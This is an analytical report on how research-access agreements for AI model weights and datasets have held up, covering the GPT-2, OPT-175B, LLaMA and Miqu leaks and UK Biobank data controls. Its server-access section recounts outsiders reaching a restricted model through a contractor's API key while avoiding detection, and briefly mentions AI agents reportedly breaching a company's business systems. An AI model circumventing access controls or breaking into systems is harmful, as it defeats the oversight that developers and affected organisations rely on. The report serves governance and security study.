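# How well research-access agreements for AI models and datasets have held up in practice

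## What is a research-access agreement, and when has one held?

A research-access agreement is a contract, licence or set of programme terms that gives approved people limited use of an AI model or a dataset for research. Recipients usually promise not to share the material and to use it only for purposes they have stated. Health studies and statistical offices share sensitive records on such terms. AI developers have done something similar since at least August 2019, when OpenAI gave four research organisations its unreleased full-size language model GPT-2 to analyse. OpenAI published its legal agreement alongside its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* so that others could reuse it.

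Research-access agreements let developers share with selected people, as a compromise between releasing to everyone and keeping everything private. In *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane writes that both alternatives create problems for developers, because a model that anyone can download is open to misuse, while outsiders cannot study a private model to check that it is safe. The value of the compromise depends on whether both sides keep to the agreement.

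### Giving a copy and giving a connection

Model weights are the numbers set during a model's training. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) defines them as the values that specify how the model transforms an input into an output. They are stored in ordinary files. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help, or train it further until its safety features stop working. They can also send the files to other people.

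A developer cannot undo handing over a copy. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, notes that the giver of information cannot take it back and that the recipient can easily pass it on. Cancelling a licence ends the recipient's legal right to the files, but the files stay on the disk until somebody deletes them, and the developer cannot see whether anybody has. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) concludes that legal protections offer little practical security once weights are public. People also retrain, compress and merge the copies and upload the results, and according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), no information about these derived models reaches the developer. That account concerns openly released weights, but the same is true of a leaked copy from the day it leaks.

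With a connection, by contrast, the model stays on the developer's servers, and users send inputs and receive outputs through a web page or an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program calls another. The developer can record requests, limit their number, withdraw a capability that turns out to be dangerous, or close an account, which ends that user's access to the model. But it cannot recall outputs that users have already saved, and a user with enough of them can train a second model to imitate the first, a technique called distillation.

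Shevlane gives DialoGPT as an example of an attempt to release a copy of a model with the dangerous part left out. Microsoft researchers released this chatbot publicly without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies were often offensive. Users could either get no text at all or find substitute code online and have the whole chatbot. Shevlane argues more generally that there is no level of technical know-how at which the recipient knows enough to do good but too little to do harm.

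### The forms that access takes

In a gated release, the developer gives copies of weights or data only to applicants whom it approves or who accept set terms. The amount of checking varies widely. On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, any user who agrees to share contact information gets access automatically unless the owner turns on manual review, according to Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*. Meta asks people who want its Llama models to fill in a form and accept a licence, then reviews their information, which can take a few days, according to Meta's *Getting the models*. Brammer thinks gating is better than no control but expects little from it, since a recipient can leak what they have downloaded. Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, a week after the company began taking requests.

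Structured access is Shevlane's term for letting people use a model through a system the developer controls, without giving them the weights. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. A developer can build them into the model, such as by training it to refuse certain requests, or into the procedure around it, such as by vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version, which would free them from the use controls. Shevlane's early example is GPT-3, which researchers could query but not download. OpenAI banned uses such as targeted political advertising and could cut off customers who violated the ban.

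A strong objection to this arrangement is that it concentrates power in the developer, who decides which researchers get access and what they may examine. Shevlane replies that developers could hand those decisions to a neutral third party, or that governments could regulate them. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) warn in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* that access rules can be too tight as well as too loose, and that overly tight rules delay safety research. The developer's power over access is the reason for judging providers as well as recipients.

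Researchers traditionally receive a copy of a dataset under a material transfer agreement, a contract their institution signs that governs the data's use, security and deletion. A copied dataset has the same weakness as copied weights. The alternative is a secure research environment, a controlled computer system in which researchers analyse data or models without taking copies away. Researchers still need to take out their results, so a well-run environment has an output check, in which a person or program inspects outgoing files to stop restricted material from leaving. Shevlane suggests the same approach for AI models, with researchers submitting code and receiving only the results of running it.

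Finally, safety evaluators, outside organisations that test a model for dangerous abilities, get access on condition of confidentiality. They often test a model before its release, and may see versions without the usual safeguards or read the model's reasoning. They must often keep information about the model secret, including the fact that it exists. METR, one such evaluator, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda" and lets only the researchers on that evaluation see what the model writes. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) warns staff about calendar entries that are visible on meeting-room screens and about forecasting on public prediction markets. It also warns them against confirming that METR does not have access to a model, because if they did this routinely, declining to do it for a particular model would reveal that METR had access.

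### What the parties sign

UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health and genetic data on about 500,000 volunteers, publishes its standard contract online and does not negotiate it, which makes it a convenient example. UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2022) is a contract with the researchers' institution, which is responsible for whatever they do. The lead researcher signs only to confirm having read and understood the terms.

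The institution may use the data for one approved project. It may not share, sell or give them to anyone else, and its researchers may not try to identify or contact a participant. It can hire a contractor for a self-contained computing task, but must first check the contractor's record. The contract gives Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that exploited Facebook users' data, as an example of a firm that would not qualify. The institution must keep the data on a protected network and tell UK Biobank within 24 hours of any suspected breach, including near misses.

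UK Biobank relies largely on recipients to confirm their own compliance. The lead researcher confirms once a year that the project complies, and when the contract ends, the institution destroys the data and confirms by email that it has done so. UK Biobank may audit a project, at most once a year, if it reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred. It pays for the audit unless it finds a material default. This right helps UK Biobank investigate a suspicion but does little to reveal problems it doesn't already suspect.

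The sanctions written into UK Biobank's agreement are severe. UK Biobank can end the contract immediately if the institution shares the data. It can also bar every researcher there from further data indefinitely and inform the offender's funders and regulators. Most liability is capped at the fee the institution paid, except for unauthorised sharing, attempts to identify participants and security incidents the institution caused. UK Biobank's own liability stays under the cap in nearly all circumstances, and it supplies the data "as is". OpenAI's agreement with its GPT-2 partners also favoured the provider, with unlimited liability for the partner and narrow liability for OpenAI.

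Control over publication varies more between contracts. UK Biobank ordinarily asks for a copy of a paper two weeks before publication and does not claim a veto, though the paper may not include data on individual participants. The GPT-2 partners had to submit manuscripts 30 days ahead, and OpenAI could refuse permission only on safety grounds. OpenAI's contracts with evaluators are stricter. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) quotes terms that require evaluators to get written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI says it reviews for confidentiality and factual accuracy, so a finding it considers inaccurate is harder to publish than one UK Biobank dislikes.

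A contract is only one layer of protection. People who run data services often assess the whole arrangement with the Five Safes, a framework that, according to Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023), originally described a secure data laboratory at the UK's Office for National Statistics. Its five headings, roughly as UK Data Service's *What is the Five Safes framework?* explains them, are:

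- **Safe data:** the holder has treated the data to protect confidentiality, for example by removing names.
- **Safe projects:** the data owner has approved the research as being for the public good.
- **Safe people:** the researchers have the training and the authorisation to use the data.
- **Safe settings:** the place where they work prevents unauthorised use.
- **Safe outputs:** somebody has screened the results, and they disclose nothing about individuals.

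*Using the Five Safes* treats projects, people and settings as matters of management, and data and outputs as matters of statistics, and holds that all five should be judged together. A file stripped of anything sensitive can be released to the public without vetting, whereas raw hospital records need careful controls on projects, people, settings and outputs. Model weights fit this framework awkwardly because, if Shevlane is right about know-how, nobody can modify a model to remove only its harmful uses, whereas a statistician can coarsen a dataset until it no longer exposes anyone. In that case, safe access to weights depends more on people and settings.

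### Three tests of whether an agreement held

An agreement may hold up well in one sense and badly in another, so the following chapters use three tests.

Containment means the material stays with the people authorised to have it. It fails if model weights appear on a file-sharing site, or if a registered researcher shares a dataset with an unregistered colleague, even if the dataset goes no further.

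An agreement holds on permitted use if the recipients use the material only for the agreed purposes. If a laboratory keeps its copy fully secure but builds a commercial product from it, in breach of a research-only licence, the agreement has held on containment but not on permitted use.

Provider performance means whether the developer or data holder supplied the access it promised. Without this test, a provider that approved nobody would have the best record. The test covers late access, access too shallow for the agreed research, and programmes that a provider announces and then leaves idle.

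If a project has ended and the institution never confirmed deletion, the data may be gone, sitting on a forgotten drive, or still in use by a new doctoral student. Such cases are best counted as unknown, and there are many of them. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) puts the number of institutions that had not confirmed deletion at about 700.

### Why nobody can give a failure rate

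A failure rate needs a count of breaches and a count of agreements, and for research access both are missing.

The first count includes only detected breaches. UK Biobank learned that its data were for sale on a Chinese marketplace when an anonymous researcher wrote to report it in April 2026. The charity's tools for finding exposed data had raised no alert, and the independent expert who reviewed the episode thought it might never have known without the tip-off. Contracts can also keep a known breach from becoming public. UK Biobank's agreement forbids the recipient to announce an incident without the charity's written consent, unless the law requires it. METR logs slips and near-misses and reviews them internally, which is good practice, but its public description of the log doesn't include the number of entries.

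Known breaches are also a skewed sample. Anyone can find weights posted on a public site or data listed for sale, but a copy quietly kept after the deadline leaves no public trace, and neither does an unpublished analysis outside the approved topic. Server access has the opposite effect because servers keep logs. A developer that monitors its users will catch misuse that would have gone unseen on a downloaded copy, and can end up with a longer list of known violations.

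The number of agreements signed is also hard to find. Under the excerpts OpenAI has published, the terms of the evaluator's contract are themselves confidential, and developers seldom disclose how many such contracts they have signed. UK Biobank, unusually, has reported that about 1,500 institutions had permission to download its data before it changed its policy in 2024. Kembery and colleagues complain that evidence is lacking across the whole subject, and that arguments about who should have access to models rest mostly on theoretical risks and benefits. The available evidence is a set of individual cases, which can show how agreements fail and what stopped some failures from spreading, but not how often agreements fail.

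The number of recipients still matters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of *n* recipients leaks it that year is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. Over five years, that chance becomes 1 − 0.99⁵ⁿ.

| Recipients | At least one leak in a year | At least one leak in five years |
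|---|---|---|
| 4 | about 4% | about 18% |
| 100 | about 63% | about 99% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The 1% is invented, and a different figure would change every cell, but the overall pattern depends less on the exact number. Even if each recipient is very careful, a file is unlikely to stay secret once a thousand of them hold it. The risk of a leak is much lower with four recipients, the number OpenAI chose for GPT-2, than with the many who can get a file through a download form.

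The assumption that recipients leak independently is doubtful, because they often share a weakness. The UK Biobank listings are an example. In two of the three cases that the charity first investigated, a person outside the project had got in through a registered researcher's account, and in all three the data left a platform that had no output check. The lack of that check raised the risk at every institution at once. Shared causes like this make leaks happen in clusters. In the extreme case where all recipients leak together or not at all, the yearly chance of a leak stays at 1% however many recipients there are, but any leak involves all of them.

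Recipients also differ in how careful they are, and this raises the chance of a leak. If ninety-nine out of a hundred would never leak and the last is certain to, the average risk is still 1%, but the chance of a leak is 100%, instead of the 63% it would be if each recipient independently had a 1% chance of leaking. Since a single public copy of a model's weights is enough to end their secrecy, the developer's risk depends almost entirely on the least careful recipient rather than the average one.

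## What happened to model weights shared only with selected recipients?

The best-documented cases are four language models that developers shared only with selected recipients between 2019 and 2024. Meta's LLaMA leaked after about a week, and a model from the French company Mistral leaked within four months. OpenAI's GPT-2 and Meta's OPT-175B each went months without a known leak, probably for different reasons.

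### GPT-2: four partners in 2019

GPT-2 continues whatever text a user gives it. In February 2019, OpenAI announced four versions, ranging from 124 million to about 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). It published only the smallest at first, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media with abuse. It published the next two sizes in May and August, watching what people did with each model before releasing a bigger one.

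In the meantime it let four organisations study the full-size model, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019). Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation written by machines, and a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies looked at how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon studied the model's biases. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether statistical methods can still detect the model's text after further training on specialised material.

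OpenAI negotiated at length with prospective partners. It thanked both those with whom it "ended up partnering" and those with whom it did not, which suggests that some talks failed. The agreement gave each partner a free, non-transferable licence for internal research on language processing, and an exhibit listed the uses approved for that partner. The partner could not pass the model to a third party, use it commercially or publish derivative works without permission. It had to update OpenAI every four weeks, submit its papers for the safety review described earlier and deliver a written report at the end. The licence expired with the evaluation period. Either side could end it sooner with 30 days' notice, and it also ended if the partner failed to fix a serious breach within 30 days of a written warning.

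Updates every four weeks are far more frequent than UK Biobank's yearly confirmation. The breach clause is less well suited to model weights, because a partner can stop an unapproved experiment within 30 days but cannot undo a leak. Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the terms also lists no right to audit the partner and no duty to delete the model afterwards.

OpenAI also used structured access, giving some partners a secure sampling interface to the larger models. Solaiman and colleagues write that partners got the model, the interface or both, but don't say which partner got what. Fewer than four copies may therefore have existed outside OpenAI.

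OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, about three months after it had announced the partnerships. The partners' results influenced that decision. Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten, and the full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI wrote that the small increase between the two largest models made it more inclined to publish. The Middlebury centre's findings were less reassuring. It trained versions of GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions and showed that they could produce propaganda for each. According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI judged in its report that the partnerships were worth repeating. OpenAI did well as a provider here, since the partners got the access they needed early enough for their findings to inform its decision.

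OpenAI did not report a leak by any partner, but its agreements covered only its own copy of the model and could not stop other groups from building one like it. By August 2019, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Students at Brown University did publish a similar model, partly to show that it was feasible. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that OpenAI could no longer rely on secrecy, because it had described the model and released smaller versions, and motivated people could reproduce the rest.

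OpenAI switched to structured access with its next model, GPT-3. It still offers its leading models that way, although in 2025 it also published the weights of two smaller ones under the name gpt-oss.

### OPT-175B: several hundred institutions in 2022

In May 2022, Meta took the same approach with a model of 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) invited applications from academic researchers and from people in government, civil society and industrial research laboratories. Only the largest model required approval. Meta openly released smaller versions with up to 30 billion parameters, with a 66-billion-parameter version to follow.

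Meta (2022) reported that by 26 July more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had requested access and it had approved 668 entities in 49 countries, including about 300 universities and 80 industrial laboratories. After twelve weeks, about one request in seven had succeeded. Staff checked every request by hand and gave priority to applicants with publications, an institutional email address and a detailed research plan. The vetting was careful, but it gave lower priority to researchers without a publication record or a university address, who may have needed access most.

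The contract was much looser than the vetting. GPT-2's partners had negotiated their contracts, but Meta's *OPT-175B License Agreement* (2022) was a standard text that took effect when the recipient clicked to accept it or began using the software. It allowed only non-commercial research and ruled out military, surveillance and biometric uses. Any breach ended the licence automatically, and Meta could revoke it at any time.

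The OPT-175B licence did surprisingly little to stop recipients from passing the weights on. It was personal, and recipients could not assign or sublicense it. Yet the same clause gave them the right to reproduce and distribute the software for non-commercial research, and another clause listed what they had to enclose with any copies. A laboratory that sent the weights to colleagues at another university could have argued that it had kept to the terms. Meta used the same licence for the smaller models that anybody could download, which may explain the wording. The licence also had no end date and did not require recipients to delete anything.

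Even so, OPT-175B does not seem to have leaked publicly in its first ten months. When LLaMA leaked in March 2023, Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first time a major technology company's proprietary model had leaked to the public. This evidence is indirect and covers only leaks a journalist could have heard about.

### LLaMA: a torrent after one week

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) announced the next model on 24 February, on terms similar to those for OPT-175B. The licence was for non-commercial research, and Meta promised to decide case by case which applicants from academia, government, civil society and industrial laboratories would get access. LLaMA was smaller than OPT-175B, with four sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, but Meta had trained it on an unusually large amount of text so that a small model would perform like a big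 one. In tests, it matched or beat several much larger models, including GPT-3.

On 3 March, somebody posted a link to LLaMA's weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* puts this a week after Meta began taking requests for access. The link was to a torrent, which lets people download pieces of a file from one another, so that no central server holds the only copy. Several more torrents soon followed. Discovering the leak took no investigation. One user even proposed on Meta's own page on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that the company add the torrent link there, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

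It is less clear who leaked the model. A Meta spokesperson did not deny the leak and said that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process". That could describe an approved researcher who broke the terms, or an outsider who obtained approval under false pretences. Analytics India Magazine reported that the leaked files still contained a unique identifier that Meta used to trace leaks, and that Meta had taken no visible action several days later. Neither Vice nor CyberScoop mentions an identifier, so this claim is uncertain. If it is right, Meta could identify whose copy had leaked but could not retrieve it.

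The number of recipients is also missing. In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta to ask how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered a server connection or a controlled environment instead of a download. VentureBeat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, declined to comment on the letter. The following month, Meta (2023) said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access to LLaMA, but that figure does not show how many it approved.

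Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights, and told reporters that its release strategy still balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta also said it would not stop its open research practices. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position, because most of the public still had no easy access to the model while anyone with bad intentions who looked for it could get it. The criticism is fair, although it fits the weeks after the leak better than the months that followed, when ordinary developers could find copies as easily as anyone else.

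In July 2023 Meta released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. It received more than 150,000 download requests in the first week, according to Meta's *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2* (2023). Applicants still filled in a form, but with so many requests, the form mainly recorded who had accepted the licence.

The leak may have hastened a move to open release that Meta was already inclined to make. *Meta releases big new open source AI large language model* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2023) attributes the change of policy to the leak, saying that Meta tried to have the copies removed, found them all over the web, gave up and embraced open release. The timing fits this account. But in its July 2022 update on OPT-175B, Meta had written that it would gather feedback before it considered extending access beyond research, so it was at least contemplating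 a wider release before LLaMA existed. The senators also noted that Meta's chief AI scientist regarded open models as key to the company's commercial success. The leak certainly left Meta with less to lose from open release, because after March 2023 it no longer had a secret to protect in that generation of models.

Meta now releases some model weights openly and withholds others, and neither method is a research-access agreement. In October 2026 it put the weights of Muse Spark Open, a model with 816 billion parameters, on several download sites. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received extra safety training for open release and that its licence has limited commercial terms. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, lists the main terms: products must carry the words "Built with Muse",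 users must follow an acceptable-use policy, and a company that makes more than $20 million a month needs a separate licence to deploy the model. Internal research is allowed. Meta kept the weights of its stronger model, Muse Wonder, unveiled a few days earlier.

### Miqu: a customer's employee in 2024

Mistral's model also leaked after a few chosen outsiders received a copy, though under a commercial arrangement. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat reported that people who tried the model found it exceptionally good, close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on one test, and noticed that it used the same input format as Mistral's models. Some guessed that the name stood for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing its numbers less precisely so that it runs on cheaper computers.

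Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed most of this on X. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained Meta's Llama 2 to make the model, so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers. It had finished the main training on the day it released its first public model, Mistral 7B, in late September 2023, so the customers could have had the model for at most four months.

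Mensch described the model as one that Mistral had distributed "quite openly", which makes Miqu a poor test of strict secrecy. He did not say how many customers had received it, what terms they had accepted, or whether the watermark, a hidden mark that identifies a copy, led Mistral to the customer. He suggested in a comment on Hugging Face that the poster might consider attribution, but did not ask for the files to be removed. The page was still up when VentureBeat published its article, and another user had already posted an unquantised version.

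Mensch could be relaxed about the leak because Mistral was already known for publishing weights and the leaked model was a few months old. He also used the occasion to hint at a better model. A similar leak would have been a serious failure for a developer that considered its model dangerous.

Mistral has since shortened the period in which its weights could leak. It presented its flagship model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and at first offered it to the public only through an API (Cornelißen, 2026, *Mistral Large 4*). It published the weights on 29 October under a modified MIT licence that lets people use the model freely unless they sell hosting. In the announcement, Mistral thanked its early-access customers for feedback it had used to improve the model during those three weeks. An API preview can provide such feedback without the weights leaving the company.

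### Do gated weights always leak?

OPT-175B is the best evidence that gated weights don't always leak, even though those of LLaMA and Miqu did. Counting recipient-years makes the cases easier to compare. One recipient-year is one recipient holding the weights for a year, or four holding them for three months each.

| Model | Recipients | Time counted | Recipient-years | Known leak in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
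| GPT-2 | up to 4 | 3 months | about 1 | no |
| OPT-175B | 668 | 7 months | about 400 | no |
| LLaMA | unknown | 1 week | unknown | yes |
| Miqu | "a few" | up to 4 months | unknown, probably small | yes |

The 668 recipients of OPT-175B on 26 July 2022 account for about 400 recipient-years up to the day LLaMA leaked, leaving out earlier use and later approvals. If each recipient had the same independent chance *r* of leaking the model in a year, the chance of no leak over that period is (1 − *r*)⁴⁰⁰. At the 1% rate used for illustration earlier, that chance is about 2%, so 1% was probably too pessimistic for this group. At 0.75%, it is 5%. The absence of a reported OPT-175B leak in that period is therefore hard to reconcile with a yearly leak rate much above 0.75% per recipient, assuming that the press would have noticed a leak and that recipients acted independently.

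By comparison, the fact that GPT-2 didn't leak is almost no evidence that its four partners were careful, though they may well have been, because they had the model for such a short time before its full release. Even if each partner had a 50% chance of leaking the model within a year, the chance that none of the four would leak it in the three months between August and the full release would have been 50%. The partners may have had the model before August, but OpenAI only announced it in February, nine months before the full release. Even over nine months, the chance of no leak would have been one in eight.

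OPT-175B went much longer without a reported leak, and among far more recipients, so a short restriction period cannot explain its record. LLaMA is a close comparison because it had the same developer and nearly the same categories of applicant, and Meta said it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier models. The biggest difference was how useful a leaked copy would have been. Meta ran OPT-175B on 16 data-centre processors. At two bytes per parameter, a common storage format, its weights take up about 350 gigabytes, while those of the smallest LLaMA take up about 14 and fit on a home computer. Within days of the LLaMA leak, 4chan users said they were running the model on their own machines. Hobbyists who wanted an OPT model could download one of the smaller versions.

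The number of requests supports the same conclusion. OPT-175B drew about 375 requests a week in its first twelve weeks, and LLaMA drew nearly 5,000 a week in its first twenty, about thirteen times as many. Some of the interest in LLaMA must have come from publicity about the leak and from the popularity of ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched between the two releases.

The other possible explanation is that Meta approved far more people for LLaMA. If it had approved 668 recipients on the first day, and each had been as likely to leak as the 0.75% ceiling allows, the chance of a leak within the week would have been about 9%. A 50% chance would have required about 4,800 recipients. Meta took twelve weeks to approve 668 people for OPT-175B, so it seems unlikely to have approved thousands for LLaMA in a few days unless it relaxed its checks, and the senators never got a public answer on whether it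 did. Low demand for OPT-175B looks like the better explanation, though a single leak is weak evidence and could have happened by chance even at 9% odds.

Demand also depends on what people can already get elsewhere. LLaMA became the most powerful language model available to the public on the day it leaked, and Miqu was immediately a candidate for the best open model, although it was old by Mistral's standards. A leak of the full GPT-2 in the autumn of 2019 would have released a model whose text readers found barely more credible than that of the version they could already download. By this reasoning, demand for restricted weights is highest when the model is much better than the open alternatives and small enough to run at home. Developers who worry about misuse also have the most reason to restrict such models.

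None of this proves that OPT-175B or GPT-2 stayed with authorised recipients, since someone can keep or pass on a copy without leaving a public trace. To prove containment, a developer would need a record of every copy and reliable evidence that each recipient had deleted theirs. The published terms for these two models provided for neither. The question stopped mattering for GPT-2 in November 2019, when the model became available to everyone. It remains open for OPT-175B, which hundreds of institutions downloaded under a licence with no end date. Since then, its containment has depended largely on low demand for unauthorised copies.

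## Has access through the developer's own servers held up better?

Server access has protected model weights better than sharing copies has. In the cases below, outsiders used restricted models without permission, one group for about two weeks, but nobody is known to have obtained the weights. Developers could also shut intruders out within hours of learning about them. Server access has done less to prevent others from copying the models' abilities, because companies have collected millions of answers to train rival models.

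### What a developer can do when it keeps the weights

A developer that keeps the weights also keeps four controls over users: identity checks, logs, limits on requests and the power to close an account. All four have gaps. An identity check covers the person who applied, who may not be the person typing. Logs reveal misuse only if a person or a program reads them. Limits apply to one account at a time, so they do little against somebody with a thousand accounts. A developer can close an account for misuse only if it detects the misuse.

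The developer also chooses the safety systems around the model. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has used this control to offer one model in two forms. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of a 186-page company document, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 has a wider set of classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only. This arrangement would not work if people could download the model, because anyone with the weights could run them without the classifiers.

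### Mythos Preview: two weeks of unauthorised use

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the series, on 7 April 2026. It withheld the model from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In testing, Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

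Anthropic instead offered access through its Project Glasswing programme, meant to give defenders a head start over attackers. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The launch partners were to use the model for defensive security work. They all reached it remotely, either from Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

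Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They supported their account with screenshots and a live demonstration. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that one member worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and that the group combined that person's access with information from a data breach at the AI training start-up Mercor. The group reportedly stayed away from offensive hacking tasks to avoid detection.

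Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. It had no indication that the activity had gone beyond that vendor or affected its own systems. Bloomberg's source also claimed the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The August risk report seems to give the outcome of the investigation. According to ai.rud.is's summary, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform in April and obtained an API key, a code that gives a program access to a model. The key worked for several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had accessed model weights or exposed customer data. This is probably the incident Bloomberg reported, since the month,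 the model, the vendor route and the two weeks match, although Bloomberg's source described one contractor rather than several. If it is, the source was also right that the group could reach more than one model.

Anthropic's quick response made little difference to the total exposure, because Anthropic knew about the access for only 90 minutes of the two weeks. The access was hard to detect because the group avoided the requests most likely to raise an alarm and worked through a vendor's environment rather than Anthropic's main API. But the group's techniques were ordinary and well known, according to IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), which called for closer scrutiny of AI vendors.

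The incident still did far less lasting damage than a leak of weights would have done. Meta could not recall LLaMA once the torrents were circulating, but the Mythos group could no longer run the model once its access ended. The group also could not retrain the model to remove its refusals, and it could share the model only by sharing a connection that Anthropic could cut. But it could keep whatever the model had written. That matters for a model like Mythos Preview because a working attack method stays useful until someone fixes the flaw. A group with worse intentions could have spent the two weeks collecting such methods.

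David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen. He told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He points out that the number of people is a better guide to the risk than the number of contracts. He also claimed that China must already have breached the model, but he was guessing from the fact that an online forum had done so.

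The access came through a contractor working for Anthropic, not through any of the partners, so even a perfect choice of Glasswing members would not have prevented it. Suppliers remain a weak point for the company. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes a later case in which AI agents reportedly entered its business systems through third-party software.

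### Sora: testers who opened the door on purpose

In November 2024, approved testers openly broke the terms of their access to Sora, OpenAI's model for making videos from text. OpenAI had given several hundred artists early access. On 26 November, some of them put up a Hugging Face page where anyone could generate Sora videos through the artists' own access. In an open letter, they complained that OpenAI was using artists as unpaid testers and for publicity, and that it had to approve anything they made before they could share it.

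The protesters said OpenAI suspended early access for all the artists after three hours. OpenAI responded that taking part was voluntary and that testers did not have to give feedback. It released a version of Sora to paying subscribers less than two weeks later.

OpenAI could act within hours because the artists had publicised their actions. Visitors to the page could take away some videos but not a copy of the model. The breach mostly hurt the other testers, who lost their access because of what a few colleagues had done. The letter also points to a cause of breaches that security measures do not address. Testers have a reason to break an agreement they think is unfair, and they are more likely to think so if it demands a lot of work and approval in return for access.

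Developers can also withdraw access more selectively. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled some access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with a US export-control directive, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Suspends Mythos Access Following Government Security Concerns* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the technology company Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept the older Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access. Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations after the government approved, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

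Anthropic could not have sorted users in this way if the users had held the weights. But the developer's control also makes server access less dependable for recipients than a download. An organisation could keep all its promises and still lose the model suddenly, perhaps in the middle of a project.

### Trusted-access programmes in cybersecurity and biology

Project Glasswing is a trusted-access programme, which gives verified users capabilities withheld from the public. These programmes exist because the same skill can help both attackers and defenders, so a model that refuses every question about exploiting software is of little use to people who fix vulnerabilities.

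Anthropic first gave access to a small number of organisations. In June 2026 it added 150 more in 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). They work in fields such as power, healthcare and communications, and some are non-profits that write code that many others rely on. Anthropic declined to name them. It also began giving trusted security teams, on request, the tools it had built to help partners find flaws faster, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

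OpenAI's scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and admits many more people. Individuals can verify their identity online, and companies can apply for whole teams. A week after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber to thousands of verified defenders, with $10 million in usage credits, according to PitchBook's analyst note *神话*.

The two approaches carry different risks. Anthropic can get to know 200 organisations, but large companies decide which of their employees use the model, and a small security firm without an invitation gets no access. OpenAI's scheme reaches smaller defenders and can tie access to a named person, but an identity check doesn't reveal whether that person plans to misuse the model.

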